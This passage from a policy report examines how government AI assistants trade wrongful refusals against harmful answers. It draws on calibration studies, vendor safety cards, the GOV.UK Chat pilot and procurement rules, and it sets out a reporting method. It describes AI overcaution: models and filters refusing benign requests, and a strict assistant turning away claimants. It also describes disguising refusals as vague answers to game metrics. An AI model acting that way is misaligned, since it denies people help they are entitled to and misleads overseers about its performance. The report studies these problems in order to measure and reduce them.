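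American federal agencies briefly had a similar option when they analysed new regulations. The White House budget office revised its guidance, Circular A-4, in November 2023. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* that the revision let agencies weight costs and benefits by how much an extra dollar is worth to people with different incomes, and they discuss problems with the data and modelling. The budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

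Data would be a problem for assistants too, because a deployer rarely knows a user's income. It could use the median income of people who receive the benefit. Asking users for their income before answering would be more accurate, but it would add another burden and probably drive some of them away.

### Whose valuation counts

Officials, taxpayers and claimants may disagree about how bad each error is. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online experiments on a related disagreement, with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. Participants judged AI systems that would decide benefit claims faster than officials but wrongly reject more people.

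In the first experiment, 987 Americans considered AI systems that would cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated their preference in each case from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. In the British experiment, which concerned Universal Credit and a four-week wait, participants accepted 5 points more per week saved.

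Within these averages, benefit claimants rated the AI almost 6 points lower than non-claimants did in both countries. When asked to answer as a claimant would, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants could earn a small bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers found no evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made people's predictions more accurate. British claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers quite well.

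In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight. An agency that asked the general public how much a quick answer matters would probably overstate its value to claimants.

That mistake would barely affect the worked example, where time accounts for only £6 of the £106. The example depends much more on how claimants compare the risk of losing a claim with the risk of acting on bad advice, and Dong and colleagues did not ask about that. Their participants also judged systems that decide claims, which people may regard differently from systems that answer questions.

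The safest course is to ask people who use the service to choose between 30 refusals and 2 harmful answers, and to report their answers separately from everyone else's. HM Treasury warns, however, that survey answers about what people would pay are often biased or inconsistent, and it prefers evidence from what people do. But behaviour can also mislead. A claimant who hangs up after an hour on hold may have run out of phone credit, so the agency can infer little about how much she values the benefit.

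### When the model misjudges its own risk

The rule works only if the estimate of *q* is reasonably accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities are far off. Language models can state how confident they are, but the accuracy of those statements depends heavily on the task.

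In one extreme case, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open research problems in mathematics (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved about 10%. On an easier task, spotting AI-generated portraits, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best at judging its own accuracy.

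Answering from documents is closer to what a government assistant does. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models questions about a folder of invented financial files. The models got 83% to 89% right when the folder held only the relevant files, and 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so a deployer that relied on their stated confidence would not have noticed which answers had become riskier.

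A deployer can partly correct a model's overconfidence if right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. In the mathematics study, about 71% of the time, a problem the model solved had a higher score than one it failed. A deployer can have experts check a few hundred drafts that the system rates as having a 10% risk of error. If 20% are wrong, the deployer should treat a 10% rating as a 20% risk.

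The correction may not work for other subjects. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which of a small model's answers to show. On questions like those it had trained on, the component showed answers to 31% of questions, compared with 20% for a simpler filter, and 14.5% of the answers shown were wrong, compared with 23%. On a different set of questions, the system scored worse than it would have by never answering. An agency that has checked its assistant's risk estimates on tax questions should therefore check them again on housing questions.

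The deployer also has to decide where to apply the threshold. Simply telling the model about it doesn't seem to work well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose up to 100 points for wrong answers, and the models still answered nearly everything. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found the same problem, but also found that models became more cautious when the penalty was part of their training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B does use its confidence when deciding whether to answer, but gives that confidence too little weight compared with the threshold in its instructions.

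Wang and colleagues got better results by ignoring the models' decisions and applying the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence. On a very hard exam with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models listed. Every model still did worse than if it had refused every question, because the estimates of *q* were bad.

The estimate is also likely to be better if the system makes it after drafting an answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that a filter separate from the main system often performs worse because it cannot account for that system's mistakes. A guardrail that reads only the question can assess whether the question is dangerous, but it cannot check whether the search found the right page.

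### Harms that should not have a price

Some people object to setting these costs at all, because putting a price on the disclosure of a refuge's address seems to treat a woman's life as something the agency may trade for shorter queues. An average *R* of £106 also obscures the fact that five people in a hundred lose £2,000 each. They had a right to the benefit, and the time other people saved doesn't compensate them.

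The estimates are also easy to skew. If a nervous department doubled *H* and halved *R* in the worked example, the threshold would fall from 26% to 8%, and each change might look reasonable on its own. A department that wanted to close its phone line could do the opposite. Officials might also add a minister's embarrassment over a bad headline to *H*. That embarrassment is not a real harm, although lost public trust can be if people stop believing correct advice. The department can make the estimates harder to skew by publishing its inputs and ranges before it sees how the assistant performs, and by having an outside body review them.

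The assistant's settings imply a ratio between the costs of the two errors even if nobody has estimated them, because the assistant still has to answer or refuse. Leaving that ratio unstated makes it harder to challenge than if it were published.

A better response to the first objection is to set fixed limits on the worst harms and use the decision rule for everything else. The limit can be a flat ban, such as never giving out the address of a refuge. For harms that no setting can rule out completely, it has to be a maximum rate. Suppose a department is choosing between three settings for an assistant that handles case files, and it will accept no more than one serious leak of personal data in five years, or 0.2 a year:

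| Setting | Expected serious leaks a year | Yearly cost of all other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 | £40,000 |
| Medium | 0.1 | £55,000 |
| Strict | 0.05 | £120,000 |

The limit rules out the lenient setting, even though that setting has the lowest cost from other errors. The department chooses the medium setting because it has the lower cost of the remaining two.

The limit still implies a price per leak. By choosing medium over lenient, the department accepts £15,000 a year in other errors to prevent 2.9 leaks, or about £5,000 per leak. By rejecting the strict setting, it declines to pay £65,000 to prevent 0.05 of a leak, or £1.3 million per leak. But officials don't have to agree on a price between those two figures, and nobody can justify extra leaks by pointing to the time saved. An auditor can also check the limit more easily than an estimate of what a leak costs.

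Wrongful refusals need limits too, because they can do severe damage. A department could require a caseworker to make same-day contact with anyone who is refused an answer and has a deadline in the next two days, regardless of the average harm a refusal does. It could also bar the assistant from using a person's nationality or dialect to estimate the risk of misuse, even if that made the estimates slightly more accurate, because an honest claimant should not lose an answer over what others in their group have done.

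## What a safety evaluation should report

A department that has chosen a cost ratio and set limits on the worst harms still needs figures to check how its assistant is doing. The company that made the model publishes some of them. The department has to produce the rest, because they depend on its own documents, rules and users.

### How AI companies report refusals

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports refusals in some detail. Anthropic tested each model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, both covering the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests with and without the standing instructions used on its consumer site, claude.ai. The table gives the percentage of harmful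 prompts that got harmful help and the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful help, no instructions | Harmful help, with instructions | Over-refusal, no instructions | Over-refusal, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

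The instructions made all four models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 requests on these subjects are harmful. With Fable 5.1, the instructions would prevent about 5 harmful replies and cause about 340 wrongful refusals. They would be worthwhile only if a harmful reply is at least 70 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If half of the requests were harmful, the instructions would be worthwhile for almost any relative weighting of harmful replies and wrongful refusals.

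Anthropic ran these tests without the filters it puts around its public models, so the results cannot show how often users of Fable 5.1 are refused. It expects the model's cybersecurity filter to keep blocking some benign work "out of an abundance of caution", and reports those blocks separately. A deployer that quoted the 0.34% as its assistant's refusal rate would omit the effects of the filter, the search and its own rules.

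Anthropic's definition of harm may not suit a public service. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many replies of this kind, including ones that discouraged drug use. A public health department might want its assistant to give advice on safer injection.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took test conversations from real use but chose ones that earlier models had handled badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and finds that Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. It also considers excessive or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss. Like Anthropic, OpenAI tested the model without its surrounding safeguards.

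Google reports changes in safety scores instead of the scores themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* says that a safety score, where lower is better, rose 1.17 percentage points from the previous model, and describes unjustified refusals as "low". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same format. A deployer can't tell from a change alone how many people an assistant would turn away. A one-point rise in the refusal rate triples the number of refusals if the rate was 0.5%, but adds only 5% to them if it was 20%.

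Outside testers have had to decide how to score refusals. When Anthropic's filters blocked a question to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. A government deployer could similarly report an assistant's accuracy on all questions alongside its accuracy on the questions it answered.

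All these figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Companies also adjust filters on models already in use. In August, Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A deployer whose users ask about biology could see its refusal rate change without making any changes to its own system.

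### What the public has learned about GOV.UK Chat

The performance section of the British government's official record of the GOV.UK Chat pilot describes how the team tested the assistant but gives no results. The team checked the question router against correctly labelled questions, and used a language model to score answers for factual precision, factual recall, relevance and grounding in GOV.UK pages. People also judged accuracy and completeness, producing estimates "for internal communication and stakeholder alignment". Elsewhere, DSIT writes that the assistant was beating industry standards on accuracy, but doesn't give a figure or name the standards.

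In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government had found about the assistant's accuracy. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on March 9 that the October 2025 pilot had "successfully prevented all attempted efforts to circumvent its safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her answer included no figures for accuracy or refusals. Preventing every attempt is a good result, but an assistant that refused every question would also achieve it.

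GDS published better information the same month, including the 90% accuracy score and the 88% in-scope answer rate. It has not broken down the other 12% by cause, although it seems to have the data to do so. DSIT records that the system keeps questions, answers and details of each language model response for 12 months, so staff could trace many non-answers to the stage that produced them. However, the system stores a question only after checking it for personal data, so messages that fail the check may be missing from the stored questions. GDS could count those rejections without keeping the messages.

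### What official rules require

None of the main American, British or European rules on government use of AI requires a deployer to publish a refusal rate.

In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which is broadly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. An assistant that decides benefit claims would normally count as high-impact, but one that only explains the rules might not, even though its refusals can stop people from claiming.

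The UK government's AI Playbook (February 2025), which is guidance for officials, tells departments to test AI systems and keep monitoring them, but largely leaves the choice of measures to the departments. The EU AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires their makers to declare the systems' accuracy. For a chatbot that only gives general information, the most relevant duty is usually to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

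A deployer could meet a requirement to test accuracy by testing only the answers its assistant gives, and not its refusals. Officials could fix this without a new law by adding a line for refusals to the impact assessment or the transparency record.

### Who decides what an assistant refuses

Some refusals come from the agency's rules and others from the vendor's. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other federal agencies, proposed a contract clause to restrict refusals based on the vendor's rules. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. However, the vendor would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

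That exception would have left many refusals in place. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) interprets the rule as limiting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is in use and go beyond what the law requires. In Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a separate filter caused most of the refusals. The clause might have removed those blocks, but the model would still have refused requests it was trained to refuse.

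The proposal came out during a wider dispute about control. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that the Pentagon had reportedly given Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The GSA clause would have applied the "all lawful purposes" principle much more widely. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* notes that the clause would have overridden the vendor's terms of service.

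Agencies have a good claim to control ordinary refusals. A vendor writes its policies for all its customers, and its filter may block a social worker's request for details of an assault that she has to record. An elected government, unlike a vendor, also answers to voters for how it runs its services. But a lawful use can still be dangerous, and the vendor usually understands its model's weaknesses better than the agency. Letting a government order a vendor to switch off any safeguard the law doesn't require also removes a check on the government's own conduct.

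The vendor and the agency have less to disagree about when the assistant handles benefits. Hardly any claimants need help that a biological weapons filter is meant to block, so the vendor could keep its strictest bans and let the agency decide the rest. The clause would also have done little for claimants, because it restricted the vendor's policies but left the agency free to refuse any question, including how to appeal against the agency's own decisions.

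After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the government could use a model only for the purposes in each contract, and only with its commercially available functions. These terms replaced a broader licence that included the March rule on refusals, and the law firm's summary does not mention that rule. The new version also distinguishes the company that trains a model from the one that sets its instructions, document sources and guardrails for a particular use, which should make it easier to work out who is responsible for a refusal. Comments were due by August 3.

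The March draft also contained some less controversial terms that would help an agency measure refusals. Vendors would have had to summarise the steps between a question and its answer, including which model handled it and what the search retrieved. They would have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one, long enough to run the same test on both. They would also have had to report any change that materially weakened safety guardrails, but the draft did not clearly require them to report stricter guardrails. A contract should require notice of both kinds of change, because an assistant with stricter guardrails could turn away thousands of people before the agency found out.

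### A reporting table

Suppose a department tests two assistants on the same 10,000 questions. All the questions are legitimate and within the assistants' remit, and experts find that the department's documents contain adequate answers to 9,500 of them. The strict assistant answers 8,000 questions and the lenient one answers 9,500.

| What to report | Strict assistant | Lenient assistant |
|---|---|---|
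| In-scope answer rate | 80% | 95% |
| Over-refusal rate, answerable questions | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| Over-refusal rate, sensitive answerable questions | 45% | 5% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 78.4% | 89.3% |
| Harmful outputs, minor | 38 | 150 |
| Harmful outputs, serious | 2 | 10 |
| Main source of wrongful refusals | Answer check (500 of 1,500) | Search (130 of 300) |
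| Over-refusal rate, English and Welsh | 15% and 30% | 3% and 6% |
| Refused users who found an answer within a week | 60% | 60% |
| Total cost at a ratio of 5 | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 10 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 20 | 2,300 | 3,500 |

The weighted total counts each wrongful refusal as 1 and each harmful output as a weight, which is how many times as bad it is as a wrongful refusal. At a weight of 5, the strict assistant's 1,500 wrongful refusals and 40 harmful outputs total 1,500 + 5 × 40 = 1,700. The lenient assistant has 1,200 fewer wrongful refusals and 120 more harmful outputs, so the two totals are equal at a weight of 10. The lenient assistant is better at lower weights and the strict one at higher weights. People who disagree about how bad harmful outputs are can use the same report if it includes this break-even weight.

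The in-scope answer rate is the easiest figure to produce, because nobody has to judge whether a refusal was right. But it includes the 500 questions that have no available answer, which the assistant should refuse. The over-refusal rate in the table excludes them, so it counts only wrongful refusals.

Sensitive questions need their own row because the overall rate would hide how often the strict assistant refuses them. The department can add a benchmark of risky-sounding prompts to this row, but should report its results separately from those for real questions.

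The assistants rank in opposite orders on the two accuracy rows. The strict assistant is more accurate on the questions it answers, but the lenient one gives 1,090 more people a correct answer. An assistant that did everything right would score only 95% on all questions, because it would refuse the 500 that its documents can't answer.

The total cost counts every harmful output equally, so the report also has to show how severe the outputs were. If the department had set a limit of five serious harmful outputs per 10,000 questions, the lenient assistant would fail at every cost ratio. The department should describe each serious case briefly, since there will be few and readers may disagree about what counts as serious.

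The department can use the row on sources to decide what to fix. The strict assistant's answer check discards 500 good answers, so rewriting the check's rules might help more people than any other change. The lenient assistant mostly needs a better search. A full report would list every layer, with the vendor's filter on a separate line.

Bias tests can miss unequal refusals completely, so the department has to count refusals for each group. Both assistants refuse Welsh questions twice as often as English ones, but the gap is 15 percentage points for the strict assistant and 3 for the lenient one. Reporting only the ratio would make the two seem equally unfair.

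The share of refused users who found an answer elsewhere affects how much weight a refusal should get relative to a harmful output. That share is the same for both assistants here, so it is reasonable to give their refusals the same weight. If only 20% of the strict assistant's refused users had found an answer elsewhere, each of its refusals would probably do more harm, and the comparison would shift in favour of the lenient assistant.

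### How to produce the figures

The test should use real questions and the whole system, including the search and every guardrail. A benchmark run on the model alone would have missed the 500 answers that the strict assistant wrote and then discarded. The department should also rerun a fixed set of test questions after every change. If the refusal rate rises on new questions but not on the fixed set, the public is probably asking different questions. If it rises on both, the assistant has probably changed.

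Software can count refusals across the whole log, but deciding which ones were wrongful takes people who know the rules. Two experts should first see each question without the assistant's reply, so that a confident refusal doesn't influence them. They decide separately:

- whether the question is legitimate and within the remit
- whether the documents contain an adequate answer
- which facts that answer has to include

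Two experts read each reply and judge whether it refused, answered correctly or could have caused harm. A third expert settles disagreements, and the department reports how often the first two agreed. At least one of the experts should come from outside the department, for example from a welfare advice charity, because officials may be too quick to decide that an awkward question was out of scope.

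The experts can read a random sample of the refusals rather than all of them. The strict assistant refused 2,000 questions. If the experts read a random 400 of those and find that 300 were wrongful, the department can estimate that 75% of all 2,000 were, or 1,500. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true number is probably between 1,400 and 1,600. A random sample of 400 from the whole log would have contained only about 80 refusals, so the estimate would have been much rougher.

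Harmful outputs are harder to estimate because they are rare. The strict assistant produced 40 among its 8,000 answers, so experts who read a random 800 would expect to find four. If they did find four, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 100. The department can improve the estimate by reading more answers on subjects where mistakes do serious harm, such as deadlines and appeals, and then giving those answers less weight in the total to correct for the extra sampling.

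Serious harm may not appear in the sample. If experts read 1,000 random answers and find no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 24 cases in 8,000 answers. The department therefore also needs to deliberately try to provoke serious mistakes, and to give users and advisers a simple way to report them. Neither method gives a rate, but both can reveal problems that a random sample would miss.

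Log samples also leave out everyone who never used the assistant. If hardly any Welsh speakers use it, the department will need test questions written by Welsh speakers, and it should report those results separately from the results for real traffic.

### How many questions to test

Small differences in refusal rates take large samples to detect. Suppose the department wants to know whether the assistant refuses one group more often than another. By the usual statistical standards, it needs roughly

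questions per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. For rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 questions in each group. Telling 5% from 10% takes only about 430, because the gap is wider.

A department that tested 200 questions in each language could easily find no significant difference even if its assistant refused one group twice as often. It should publish the margin of error with the result, so that nobody mistakes a weak test for evidence of equal treatment. It also needs more questions if each person asks several, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other.

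If 5% of questions are in Welsh, a random sample would need 46,000 questions to include 2,300 Welsh ones. The department can use a much smaller sample by taking every Welsh question and a small share of the English ones. To calculate an overall rate, it then weights each language by its share of real traffic.

### Objections to publishing refusal figures

Publishing a refusal rate could encourage deployers to let assistants give unsafe answers. If a minister demanded a rate below 2%, deployers might reach it most quickly by weakening the guardrails or by replacing refusals with vague replies that the software counts as answers. SNAP's payment error rate shows the danger of tying money to a measure of only one kind of error. Publishing the refusal rate beside the rate of harmful outputs is less risky than setting a target, because readers can see whether a fall in one came with a rise in the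 other.

A department can measure refusals much more precisely than harmful outputs, so its officials may pay more attention to the refusal rate simply because it looks more reliable. Reporting the margin of error for both rates would help, as would counting a response as a refusal if it avoids the question without openly refusing. Deployers should not set a target for refusals without also setting one for harmful outputs.

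Sampling logs raises a privacy problem because people tell a benefits assistant about illnesses, debts and violent partners without expecting a panel of experts to read about them. A department should tell users that staff may review their conversations. It should also limit who sees the sample, delete it after labelling and publish only totals. Even a total could identify someone in a very small group, so the department should combine several months of data or withhold the figure.

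Anthropic had a language model grade samples of real traffic to measure how often its cybersecurity filters blocked defensive work. For some samples, it combined the results in a way that protected users' privacy. A department could do the same to reduce the amount that people have to read, provided that experts checked some of the model's grades.

Removing personal details can also spoil the test. If a refusal happened because a question mentioned Iran or a history of assault, deleting those words hides the cause. Staff should replace a real name with an invented one of similar origin and keep the facts that affect the answer. If those facts would still identify the person, privacy should come first.

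A small council may not have the staff for the full evaluation, which would take 200 hours if two experts each spent five minutes on each of 400 refusals and 800 answers. But one official could read 100 refusals in little more than a day. If 75 of them were wrongful, the margin of error would be about 8 or 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the assistant has a serious problem. Reading the refusals would often reveal the cause too. An agency that doesn't do at least this much each quarter has little basis for claiming that its assistant works well.

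Councils could also share the expensive parts of an evaluation. Many answer similar questions about council tax, parking and housing, so a central body could maintain a common set of test questions with expert labels. Each council would add some questions about its local rules. Vendors could report how many questions their filters blocked. Council staff would then mainly need to read a sample of refusals and phone some of the people who got them.
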